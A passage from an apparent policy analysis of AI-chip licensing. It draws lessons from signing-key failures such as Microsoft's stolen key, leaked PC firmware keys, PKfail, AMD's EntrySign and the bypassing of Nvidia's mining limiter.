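Microsoft could withdraw its key quickly because its own servers checked the tokens. It set them to reject tokens signed with the key, cleared stored credentials that depended on it, and fixed the mail software. The group almost immediately went back to phishing (sending deceptive emails) to try to regain access. It also tried to sign new tokens with the withdrawn key, and these failed attempts helped Microsoft work out what the group had been doing.

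Customers did not have to do anything, which was fortunate because some thought Microsoft's warnings were spam. Congressman Don Bacon, whose personal account the group had entered, found the email advising him to change his password so odd that he changed it directly instead of using the link. If a chip regulator withdrew a key, it might need thousands of honest owners to act on a similar message by installing new firmware.

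Even in the cloud, Microsoft did not fully control which applications trusted the stolen key. The security company Wiz found that the key could have signed tokens for many other applications, including some run by outside companies. Those companies checked tokens themselves, and an application with a stored copy of Microsoft's key list could keep trusting the stolen key until it fetched a new list. The Board noted that these outside services also could not check tokens against the issuer's records.

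An offline chip is an extreme case of the same problem, because it carries its own copy of the public key and never has to contact the regulator's computers. Under either of Petrie's designs, a regulator might learn of a theft as quickly as Microsoft did and still be unable to make existing chips reject forged licenses without the owners' cooperation.

The regulator would probably learn of a stolen signing key much later, if at all. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because Microsoft's servers recorded each access to a mailbox, and CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating those records. A forged license could leave such a record only with the chip's owner, who is the person using it. The regulator also could not search its own logs to count the chips that had run on forged licenses, as Microsoft did to find its victims.

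A database like Google's would help with chips that inspectors can reach. If the regulator recorded every license it issued, an inspector could look up the last license ID stored in a chip of the 2024 design and spot an ID that the regulator had never used for that chip. The owner might escape detection by copying the ID of a genuine license, and the check wouldn't help with smuggled chips whose location the regulator didn't know.

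Retiring an old key on schedule would also be harder with offline chips. Microsoft's servers can check the date, so they could be programmed to reject a key after a certain day. An offline chip's owner can feed it a false date, and Petrie's designs measure use in clock cycles or operations instead. A retirement date written into such a chip would have no effect unless the designers added a clock that the owner could not reset.

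The missing check in Microsoft's mail software would also be more dangerous in a chip, because Microsoft corrected its software within days, but a chipmaker could not correct the same mistake in circuits it had already sold. A chip that trusts only one license key can't confuse it with another, but designers may want to add a backup in case they lose the first key, different keys for different regulators, or a key for test licenses that engineers use before the chips go on sale. The chip would then have to check what each key was allowed to approve as well as whether the signature was valid. If it skipped that step, a thief could steal the least protected key and use it to sign unlimited licenses.

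## Leaked and badly chosen firmware keys in PCs and servers

Microsoft withdrew its stolen key from its own servers within days. PC makers that leaked firmware keys between 2022 and 2025 had a harder problem, because customers already had the computers that trusted those keys. The makers could send an update to replace a key stored in rewritable memory, but a machine with the key's hash fused into its hardware will trust the leaked key permanently.

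Most of the public evidence comes from Binarly, a security company that collects PC and server firmware and searches it for known faults. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, by Binarly's Matrosov and Pagani (2025), reviews the leaks and checks which products still relied on the keys.

### Boot Guard and Secure Boot

Many PCs with Intel processors check signatures in two layers. Intel Boot Guard checks the PC's firmware, and UEFI Secure Boot then checks the software that the firmware loads. (UEFI is the standard for modern PC firmware, which many people still call the BIOS.) People often confuse the two, according to *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard*, an advisory from CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates responses to software flaws.

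Boot Guard works in four steps, which Matrosov and Pagani outline.

1. The processor runs a small program that Intel has signed.
2. This program checks a short file called the key manifest against a hash in the hardware. The PC maker holds the key that signs the manifest, and the hash ties the machine to that key permanently.
3. The program uses the key manifest to check a second file, the boot policy manifest, which has its own signing key.
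4. It uses the boot policy manifest to check the first block of the PC maker's firmware, which then starts.

Secure Boot then takes over, using a hierarchy of keys (Microsoft, 2025). The top key, called the Platform Key, usually belongs to the PC maker and controls who may have a Key Exchange Key. Holders of a Key Exchange Key, normally including Microsoft, can change two lists in the firmware's memory. The first contains the certificates and programs that the PC trusts, and the second contains those it must refuse. Secure Boot revokes a certificate or program by adding it to the second list.

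Someone with the private half of the Platform Key can approve a new Key Exchange Key, add their own certificate to the trusted list, and run any program before Windows starts. A stolen Boot Guard key is even more powerful, because the thief can sign altered firmware that skips the Secure Boot checks.

### Leaks from Lenovo's supplier, MSI and Clevo

In October 2022 a GitHub user published six gigabytes of files about firmware for Intel's Alder Lake processors, including code from Intel, Lenovo and the firmware supplier Insyde. Matrosov and Pagani could not tell whether the user had made a mistake or meant harm. The files included five private Boot Guard keys and one key for Intel's Integrated Sensor Hub, a small processor that handles a computer's sensors. Together the six keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

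The next leak came in April 2023, when a ransomware gang called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. Four Boot Guard keys in the files affected 116 MSI devices. Another 27 keys, which MSI used to sign firmware images, affected 57 products. A further key, of a type that Intel provides for PC makers, affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

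The MSI leak also put other companies' customers at risk. Binarly (2025) found a Boot Guard key from the MSI files on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. Buyers of those devices were relying on MSI's security, probably without knowing it.

Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their own names, published two of its own private Boot Guard keys in its firmware update packages. A program in the packages contained the keys, and some other files held them unencrypted. Someone pointed this out on a firmware forum, and in March 2025 the developer Thierry Laurion told Binarly about it.

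Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 15 firmware images that relied on the keys. Twelve were for Gigabyte laptops, one was for an XPG laptop, and two had no brand name. CERT/CC reported that by October Clevo had apparently removed the software containing the keys but had not announced a remedy for machines that trusted them.

All these counts are probably too low, because Binarly can match a leaked key only to firmware it has collected. They are also counts of products or firmware versions, and one popular laptop model could account for more machines than a dozen obscure ones, so they don't show how many machines were at risk.

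The leaks stem from how companies stored their keys. Matrosov and Pagani found private keys that companies had left unencrypted or had encrypted with weak passwords. In 2010, Gutmann had complained about the same habits among software developers. Keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) would have prevented the Clevo leak.

### Why the exposure is permanent

A PC maker whose Boot Guard key leaks can easily generate another, but it can't make existing machines accept it. They would reject firmware signed with the new key because that key doesn't match the fused hash. The maker therefore has to keep using the leaked key to sign updates for machines it has already sold, and those machines can't distinguish its updates from firmware that a thief has signed with the same key.

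Matrosov and Pagani used Binarly's scans to calculate what share of each year's firmware releases contained leaked Boot Guard keys. The share peaked around 2023, but some firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks.

For most PC owners the risk is fairly limited. An attacker must first get write access to the memory chip that holds the firmware, either by handling the machine or by taking over privileged software on it. The leaked key then lets him install hard-to-detect firmware that spies on the owner. If the public half of a license key were hardwired into an AI chip, as in Petrie's 2025 design, a leak of the private half would be just as permanent, and the attacker would be the chip's owner.

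The Jetson Thor modules avoid part of this problem because one fused hash covers sixteen keys. If an Intel PC had spare keys like these, its maker could switch to the next one after a leak. The maker would still have to persuade owners to revoke the leaked key on their machines, and it would have to store the spare keys where the same thief could not reach them.

### Test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST"

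In 2024, Binarly discovered a larger problem while adding Secure Boot checks to its scanner. Some PCs had a Platform Key labeled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". AMI (American Megatrends International) supplies firmware that PC makers adapt for their own products. It had generated the keys for testing and probably included them as examples. PC makers were supposed to replace them, but many shipped products with the test keys still in place.

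*PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024) reports that the private half of one of these keys appeared publicly on GitHub in January 2023, in files from the computer maker AAeon. The owner of the files deleted them in May, and in June AMI sent GitHub a copyright notice covering the remaining copies. By then someone had also saved the files to the Internet Archive. PC makers had been using the key in firmware since 2018 and were still using it when Binarly published its findings in July 2024.

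Binarly, which named the problem PKfail, searched about 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. It found test keys in 10% of them, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years. The images contained 22 different test keys, one of which was in 483 products that six makers released between January 2015 and March 2024.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities already had an entry for the same kind of mistake in 2016, but eight more years passed without a general fix. This suggests that makers did not routinely check which keys their finished products trusted, even though a search for the words "DO NOT TRUST" would have found most of the bad keys.

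Binarly also set up a website where people could test their own firmware. Matrosov and Pagani report that users uploaded 13,125 images, of which 1,380 (10.5%) had untrusted keys. The users were not a random sample, but the rate is close to that in Binarly's own collection. The affected devices included game consoles, cash machines and voting machines as well as PCs. Some had test keys from Insyde, so the fault extended beyond AMI's customers.

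PKfail affected more products than the Boot Guard leaks, but PC makers could repair it with a firmware update that replaces the Platform Key, because no fuse holds that key's hash. Replacing the key may not be enough, since an attacker could already have used it to add their own certificates. Binarly therefore advises makers and owners to also check and replace the Key Exchange Keys and both lists.

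The number of affected new products had been rising steadily until Binarly's announcement and then fell sharply. In May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani reported that they had found no affected devices among those released so far that year, and in October they said almost none. These figures cover new firmware, not how many owners of older machines installed a fix, and a PC that was never updated would still trust the test key.

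### A test key that may be permanent

Binarly found another "DO NOT TRUST" label in the baseboard management controller of some Supermicro servers. This controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. Supermicro had signed the controller's first bootloader with a test key, so Binarly thought the public half of the key might be in memory that can be written only once, in which case no update could remove it.

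Supermicro rejected the finding. It pointed out that nobody had leaked the key, and said it protected the key in the same way as its production keys. It also said that further code in the controller's ROM checked the whole firmware image using only production keys.

Matrosov and Pagani agreed that the key had not leaked and thought the extra check was possible. They doubted that the two kinds of key were equally well protected, because Supermicro's production certificates were valid for less time and appeared to come from an HSM. When they looked again in 2025, the latest firmware still used the test key.

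If the ROM makes the extra check, a thief with the test key could not do much. If it doesn't, the servers are safe only as long as Supermicro keeps secret a key that its own engineers labeled untrustworthy. Customers can't easily find out which is true, because they would have to examine the ROM code or trust the company.

### Few keys or many

A maker can limit the damage from a leak by using different keys for different products. Matrosov and Pagani counted the different Platform Keys in the firmware of ten companies from 2021 to 2025. Five of those companies illustrate the range.

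| Maker | Different Platform Keys, 2021–2025 | Different Platform Keys in 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 178 | 94 |
| Dell | 28 | 12 |
| Gigabyte | 15 | 6 |
| Acer | 7 | 3 |
| HP | 3 | 3 |

HP has only three keys to protect and track, but if one leaked, the company might have to update a large share of the PCs it had sold. A leaked Lenovo key would probably affect far fewer machines, but Lenovo has to protect many more keys and know which products use each one. The key counts come from the firmware, so they don't show whether a company chose its number of keys deliberately, and they may include test keys.

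Having many keys limits the damage from a theft only if the thief can't take them all at once. MSI's 27 leaked image-signing keys affected 57 products, or about two per key, so losing just one would have done little damage. But all 27 were in the files the gang took, so MSI had the trouble of managing many keys and got little of the benefit. MSI had fewer Boot Guard keys, with about 29 devices per key, and the gang took four of those too.

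Sharing keys between companies also defeats the purpose of having separate ones. A PC maker could have had dozens of Platform Keys and still shipped some models with one of AMI's test keys, leaving those models exposed to a leak from AAeon. Batch keys for AI chips would have the same two problems. The authority would have to store them separately, and nobody could be allowed to reuse one in another batch for convenience.

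### EntrySign and AMD's choice of hash

Google researchers were able to forge AMD's signatures even though its signing key had not leaked, because AMD had chosen an unsuitable way of checking signatures. They named the flaw EntrySign.

The signatures were for microcode, the low-level instructions that determine how a processor carries out each command. AMD can correct some faults in processors it has already sold by releasing new microcode, which they are supposed to accept only if AMD has signed it. In early 2025, Google published a way to make microcode updates that AMD's processors accepted as genuine.

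A signature covers a digest of a file, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can make a second file with the same digest. Hash functions are designed to prevent that. Openwall (2025), which runs mailing lists for reporting security flaws, quotes Google's explanation that AMD had instead used a function called CMAC. CMAC combines a file with a secret key, so that two parties who share the key can detect tampering by anyone who doesn't have it. Anyone who knows the key can construct different files that give the same result, and a signature valid for one is then valid for the others.

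Every AMD processor had to contain the CMAC key to do the check. AMD chose an example key printed in the NIST publication that defines CMAC. According to Matrosov and Pagani, Google found the key in a processor from the first Zen generation and established that AMD had reused it until at least the fourth.

The printed key may not have been the main mistake, though it attracted most of the attention. In oss-sec's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant argues that the researchers apparently had the key before they realized where it came from, so any other fixed key would have led to the same result. He adds that with HMAC, a similar function built on an ordinary hash, even a published key would have done no harm.

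That seems right, because a secret that is in every processor is only as safe as the processor that is easiest to take apart, and someone was likely to extract it eventually. But using the example key made matters worse in one respect, because other attackers didn't have to extract anything.

To attack someone else's computer with a forged update, an attacker also needed administrator access, TechSpot reports. The attacker could then change what the processor's instructions did. In one example, the instruction that supplies random numbers always returned 4. Programs that relied only on this instruction to generate keys would have produced predictable keys. Matrosov and Pagani consider such changes very difficult to detect.

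Nobody had stolen AMD's signing key, so AMD could keep it and fix the check by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the faulty check happens so early that an operating system update cannot fully fix it, and that owners need new firmware from the maker of their PC or server. The flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, so a complete repair depends on many manufacturers releasing firmware for machines that may be years old.

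AMD's first announcement covered only its EPYC server processors. Binarly noticed that corrected microcode was going out for Ryzen processors, which are used mainly in PCs, and AMD later issued an advisory that included them.

If a licensed AI chip checked signatures as badly as AMD's processors did, its owner could forge licenses without stealing the regulator's key from its HSM. The regulator would therefore find no sign of a theft.

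### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

In the Boot Guard leaks and PKfail, makers had to deal with keys that were already public. Microsoft, by contrast, had years to prepare to replace the original Secure Boot certificates, which expired in 2026. Windows PCs had carried the same set since Microsoft introduced Secure Boot, and Cybersecurity Dive put the number of devices at more than one billion.

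The 2011 certificate for authorizing changes to Secure Boot's lists expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft had created their replacements in 2023. It split the certificate for other companies' software into two, one for boot loaders and one for option ROMs, which are small programs on add-in hardware such as graphics cards. A machine that needs to trust other companies' option ROMs no longer has to trust their boot loaders too.

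That separation could prevent some attacks. In 2025 Binarly found a flawed program that Microsoft had signed under the 2011 certificate it used for other companies' software. Attackers could use the program to bypass Secure Boot on any device that trusted the certificate, even if the owner had no need for the program.

Microsoft sent out the new certificates gradually through Windows Update. The first group of "high confidence" devices, on which Microsoft expected the change to work, dates from January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). By June that group included the vast majority of supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026). Microsoft was still installing certificates in September and expected to continue for months.

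Microsoft could not complete the change to its new Key Exchange Key alone, because only a PC's manufacturer can authorize changes at the root of Secure Boot (Microsoft, 2026). The manufacturer has to approve the new key using its own Platform Key. A company with three Platform Keys has to do this three times, while one with 94 has to do it 94 times and match each approval to the right machines. Having many keys limits the damage from a theft but makes a planned replacement more work.

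Some firmware could not accept the change. Microsoft told administrators that this depended on the firmware's capabilities, not the device's age, so an old PC that its maker no longer supported might update without difficulty. A PC with faulty firmware that its maker would not fix had to keep the old certificates. Microsoft paused or blocked updates on models with known problems.

The worst problems involved BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption feature. BitLocker checks measurements of the start-up process before unlocking the disk, and a change to the trusted certificates can alter those measurements. The user must then enter a recovery key, which they may not have. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Secure Boot AMA June 2026 highlights fleet risks* (2026) warned that administrators who forced the update could lock many company machines this way.

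Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) collected complaints from a help session that Microsoft and PC makers held in July.

- An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops found that forcing the new certificates onto a test machine with the latest firmware made it ask for a recovery key every time. Going back to the previous firmware solved the problem, but he could hardly do that on thousands of machines.
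- Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new entries in the trusted list but not the new Key Exchange Key.
- A third complained that HP had removed some older models from its list of supported devices after deciding that their memory had no room for the new certificates.

One of the site's writers gave up on a desktop PC and replaced its motherboard. These cases show that a maker can fail to replace a key even when nobody is attacking and everyone involved wants the change to succeed. We can't use them to estimate how often the update failed, because people who attend a help session are likely to be the ones with problems.

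The replacement did little harm. Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) reported in November that the last expiry had not stopped any PCs from starting. PCs without the new certificates still receive most Windows updates, but they get no new protection for the start-up process and will not be able to install future major releases of Windows.

The change went smoothly partly because Microsoft skipped the hardest step, which was making every PC reject the old certificates. Microsoft added new certificates and stopped signing with the old ones, but PCs that missed the update still run software signed under the old ones. A thief who had copied one of the 2011 signing keys could probably still use it against those PCs. Rejecting the old certificate would stop him, but a PC that did so before it had the new certificate and a newly signed boot loader would no longer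 start Windows.

Even smaller revocations have gone wrong. In July 2024 Microsoft updated its list of programs that PCs must refuse, but the UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintains the standard, did not include the additions in its own copy. For about six months, devices that used the Forum's copy would still run programs publicly known to be exploitable. Matrosov and Pagani say the industry's common source is now a list that Microsoft maintains on GitHub.

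Microsoft is already preparing another change, to signatures that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Linington reports in *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* that the new signatures will be optional in the 27H2 version of Windows and the default in 2028. PC makers must provide 256 kilobytes of memory for firmware settings, which should leave more room for the new keys than some of HP's older models had.

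## Nvidia's mining limiter and its 2022 breach

PC firmware keys mostly protect a machine's owner from other people. In February 2021, Nvidia began selling graphics cards that restricted their owners, as licensed AI chips would. The cards ran at about half speed when mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Many owners wanted this limit gone, and mining software removed it from most models in a little over fourteen months. During that time, hackers broke into Nvidia and demanded that the company remove the limit.

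### How the limiter worked

In 2021, Ethereum paid people whose computers won a race to complete a repetitive calculation. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find any. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect specific features of Ethereum's mining calculation and cut the hash rate, the number of attempts per second, by around 50%.

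Nvidia's purpose was commercial. It wanted gamers to be able to buy its gaming cards. In the same announcement, it launched a separate line of processors for miners that had no display outputs, so they would be of little use to gamers.

A limit in the driver alone would have been easy to remove, because the owner could install a modified driver. According to Tom's Hardware, an Nvidia spokesperson said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented this. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the protection relied on signature checks, so the card would reject altered firmware or drivers. Petrie's 2024 licensing design relies on the same kind of check.

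### Nvidia's own test driver

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, two German technology sites found that a new driver, version 470.05, let the card mine at full speed. Nvidia had released the driver to software developers and testers of early Windows versions. It said it had inadvertently included internal development code that removed the limiter "in some configurations", and it withdrew the driver.

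By then many people had copies of the driver. Nvidia had signed it, so the cards accepted it, and it had no expiry date. Smith concluded that miners could keep using it indefinitely. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limiter, so miners could not have avoided it by installing an older one.

The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, whereas large mining operations preferred Linux. The driver also still ran some other checks, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer. Miners often use narrow connections so that they can attach many cards to one machine.

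Rollback protection would not have prevented the mistake, because driver 470.05 was newer than the drivers with the full limiter. Nvidia could have blocked 470.05 afterwards by raising the minimum version the cards accepted, but only on cards whose owners installed the change. A better precaution would have been to make the test driver run only on particular cards belonging to Nvidia's engineers, in line with Cooper and colleagues' advice on test keys.

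The makers of a licensed AI chip would face the same risk. Their engineers would need firmware without the license check to test chips, and if they signed it with the normal firmware key, one copy sent to the wrong people would unlock every chip that accepted it.

### How miners restored full speed

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and had its partners label them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter would not apply to cards people had already bought. Nvidia therefore never tried the hardest part of Petrie's proposal, persuading existing owners to install a restriction on hardware that works without one.

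The first widely used bypass for these cards came on 15 August 2021. A new version of the mining program NBMiner raised Ethereum mining from 50% of full speed to 68–70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Some miners also got full use of their cards by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.

On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had fully unlocked the cards, The Cryptonomist reported. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, testers at the Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 million hashes a second on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 85–88 million with earlier methods. Some owners of other models reported mixed results. The announcement excluded two recent models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter.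 NiceHash soon achieved a 90% unlock on both, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. In October, Nvidia released driver 522.25, which no longer had the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) notes that the release notes did not mention the change, and attributes the removal to a wish to clear old stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) rejects that explanation because mining was no longer profitable even at full speed.

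The miners do not seem to have needed any of Nvidia's keys. Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that NBMiner worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on Windows and Linux. Those drivers were genuine, so the signature checks could work as Nvidia intended. The weakness was probably in how the driver recognized mining, since a program that changes how it does the calculation may no longer match the pattern the driver was built to detect. NiceHash did not reveal its method, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*.

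Petrie noted that a license check avoids this problem because it does not have to recognize what the chip is computing. The more detailed rules that flexHEG would allow, such as a cap on the computing used for one AI model, would bring the problem back. The guarantee processor would have to recognize which work was for that model, and the owner could try to disguise that work.

### The Lapsus$ breach

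An intruder broke into Nvidia's systems on 23 February 2022, between the partial bypass of the mining limiter and the full one. Nvidia confirmed to Fox Business that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information and was leaking it online (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had more than a terabyte of data.

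SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, written on 3 March, reports that Lapsus$ had released the source code for Nvidia's drivers, including those for its data center and AI chips, along with internal documentation and simulation files. It had also released configuration files for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, which Nvidia had not yet launched. Lapsus$ threatened to release another 250 gigabytes of hardware files, which it said contained chip designs and full details of Falcon, the control and security processor in Nvidia's GPUs. The group is not known to have done so.

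HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reports that Lapsus$ offered to "forget about" the hardware files if Nvidia released firmware that removed the mining limiter from all its 30-series cards. According to PortSwigger, the group then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers permanently open source and set a deadline of 4 March.

Lapsus$ was also selling what it said was its own bypass for the limiter, first for $10 and later for $1 million. SemiAnalysis says the group used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limit. Such a driver would still have had to get past the card's signature check, and it is unclear whether it did.

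Lapsus$ did not have the key that signs GPU firmware, so it could not produce the update itself and tried to make Nvidia sign one. Nvidia did not give in, and the limiter stayed in place until October. Tamper-resistant storage does not stop this kind of attack, because the extortionist wants the key's rightful holder to sign with it. A chipmaker with a license check in its firmware might face the same demand from someone with more damaging files, or from a government able to threaten its staff or its sales.

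Nobody has publicly reported that a GPU firmware key leaked in the breach, and no forged Nvidia firmware is known to have come from it. The stolen source code would help someone look for flaws or write an altered version of the software, but would not let them sign it. The lack of reports is only partly reassuring, because Lapsus$ published only about 20 gigabytes of the terabyte it claimed to have, and anyone who had bought a firmware key from the group would have had good reason to keep quiet. It is unclear whether the source code helped NiceHash, which announced its full bypass about ten weeks after the break-in.

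### Two expired certificates

The release did include two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and their private keys. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that one certificate was valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. These certificates identify Nvidia as the author of Windows programs and drivers, so the keys could not sign GPU firmware.

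Malware with Nvidia's signature appeared within days, as ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the certificate that had expired in 2014 was more useful to criminals because Windows still accepted drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Windows made this exception to keep old hardware working. Revoking the expired certificate risked blocking some of Nvidia's older drivers, the same problem Gutmann had described with Realtek's certificate.

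Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes one use of the leaked certificate. Criminals linked to the Cuba ransomware group had a driver that shut down security software so they could encrypt a victim's files. A version with Nvidia's signature turned up on 20 September 2022, almost seven months after the breach and after the issuer had revoked the certificate.

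Nvidia no longer needed keys whose certificates had expired four and eight years earlier, but copies were still on its network. It could have destroyed them without affecting anything it had already signed.

### Genuine signatures on the wrong software

The ransomware group soon got Microsoft to sign its malware, without a stolen key. Sophos found eleven related drivers, one with Nvidia's signature and seven with a signature from Microsoft's own hardware compatibility program. Microsoft is supposed to examine drivers before it signs them, and Sophos could not explain how these had passed.

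The best-known case of this kind is the 2020 compromise of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and planted a program in it. The program waited for a build to begin, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the product as usual and sent it out as an update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The first infected updates went out in March 2020, and the security company FireEye discovered the attack that December.

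The signing key never had to leave SolarWinds, and a hardware security module (HSM) would have signed the altered version too. The same was true of Nvidia's test driver, though nobody meant any harm in that case. If an intruder removed the license check from an AI chip's official firmware just before the chipmaker signed it, every chip that installed the release would run without a license.

SolarWinds' customers had a reason to look for the altered code, because attackers were using it to spy on them. The owner of an unlocked AI chip would not report the problem, so the chipmaker would have to find it on its own, ideally before release. It could, for example, have separate teams build the firmware from the same source and compare the results.

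### What outsiders know about AI chips' security

Nvidia's data center chips have better protection than the gaming cards of 2021. Nvidia says its Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defenses against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks a signature. Hopper added a root of trust on the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that once a Hopper or Blackwell GPU has loaded its firmware, the hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset.

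Petrie quotes a product brief for one version of the H100 in which Nvidia also lists rollback protection and key revocation. According to the brief, a separate security chip called the CEC provides both and checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start. Key revocation could spare Nvidia the problem that PC makers had with leaked Boot Guard keys.

Nvidia's undated notice *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* shows how easily such a feature can disappear. Nvidia could not get enough of the security chips, so it began offering versions of the A100 and five other data center cards without them. These cards kept secure boot and rollback protection, which the GPU could provide by itself, but lost key revocation and firmware attestation. Nvidia expected the remaining protection to be enough for most customers, and it was probably right about ordinary buyers. But a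 regulator would have faced two kinds of A100, with different part numbers, and only one kind could revoke a stolen key and report what firmware it was running.

Independent evidence on how well these protections work is scarce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the record of hardware security features mixed at best. Its examples include failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, and a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a highly certified security component. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust products. Some products have become more secure. For example, people can now jailbreak an iPhone with publicly known methods only if its owner hasn't updated it for several years.

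Most of these examples concern processors and phones rather than AI chips. The number of known flaws in a product depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. Security academics consulted for the paper said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Another expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade the companies to give up performance for security. If an AI chip has no known flaws, that might only mean that few capable people have tried to break it.

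Nvidia has since become somewhat more open to outside security researchers. According to the paper, the company had no bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws, but Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, announced one in July 2025. Nvidia also credits outside researchers who reported flaws in 2026, including Alex Matrosov of Binarly, who is credited with four.

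Nvidia's public bug bounty program does not cover the features that licensing would rely on. As of late November 2026, it offered rewards for flaws in two sets of software tools, one for writing GPU programs and the other for running them in isolated containers. It did not list GPU firmware or secure boot, and its rules excluded attacks that need physical access. The highest reward was $15,000, about half the price of one H100. Someone who found a way to run thousands of unlicensed chips could sell it for far more.

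Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. The standard has four levels, and the top two have the strongest requirements for resisting physical attack. Validation gives a buyer some assurance that the chip's cryptography meets the standard, but it is different from having experts spend months trying to defeat a license check.

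Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker might extract the identity keys in Nvidia's chips with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. They propose recognizing each chip by measurable characteristics of its hardware instead, which would leave no key to steal. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

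Petrie recommended that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chipmakers test a licensing system before anyone relies on it. He also suggested a bounty funded by the chipmakers, or looser export controls on chips in which nobody found serious flaws. Either would give a chipmaker a financial reason to care whether the license check worked.

### From a sales policy to national security

Nvidia had little to lose if the mining limiter failed. It had already sold the card, and a miner who removed the limit might buy more. A government could punish a chipmaker for a weak license check, or refuse to let it export the chips, so the company would probably put more effort into the design. It could also use the stronger hardware in its data center products, and it would not have to distinguish mining from gaming. For these reasons, the limiter's failure is weak evidence that a license check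 would fail too.

The limiter also faced weaker opponents than a license check would. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned around $5 a day. The limiter halved that, so removing it was worth perhaps $2.50 a day per card, which was enough to keep several groups of programmers working on it. Unlocking a smuggled H100 that won't run without a license would raise its value from almost nothing to up to $30,000. Those trying could include a foreign intelligence service with its own chip laboratories.

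NiceHash could advertise its bypass to miners on Twitter and give it to anyone with a suitable card, whereas a company that openly sold forged AI licenses could expect to be prosecuted. The threat of prosecution might slow the spread of a bypass, but probably not among people who are already smuggling chips.

Nvidia could also accept a partial and temporary success, because the shortage was going to end anyway. Apart from the test driver, there was no widely used bypass for most of the restricted cards for almost six months, and for the next nine months miners usually got about 70% of full speed. Governments would want a license check to hold for as long as the chips were useful, which could be several years. They would also need the chipmaker to keep the check in place. Nvidia removed its limiter with an ordinary driver update when it no longer needed it, and under Petrie's firmware design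 a chipmaker could remove a license check in the same way.

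## Split custody in the Clipper chip and the internet's root key

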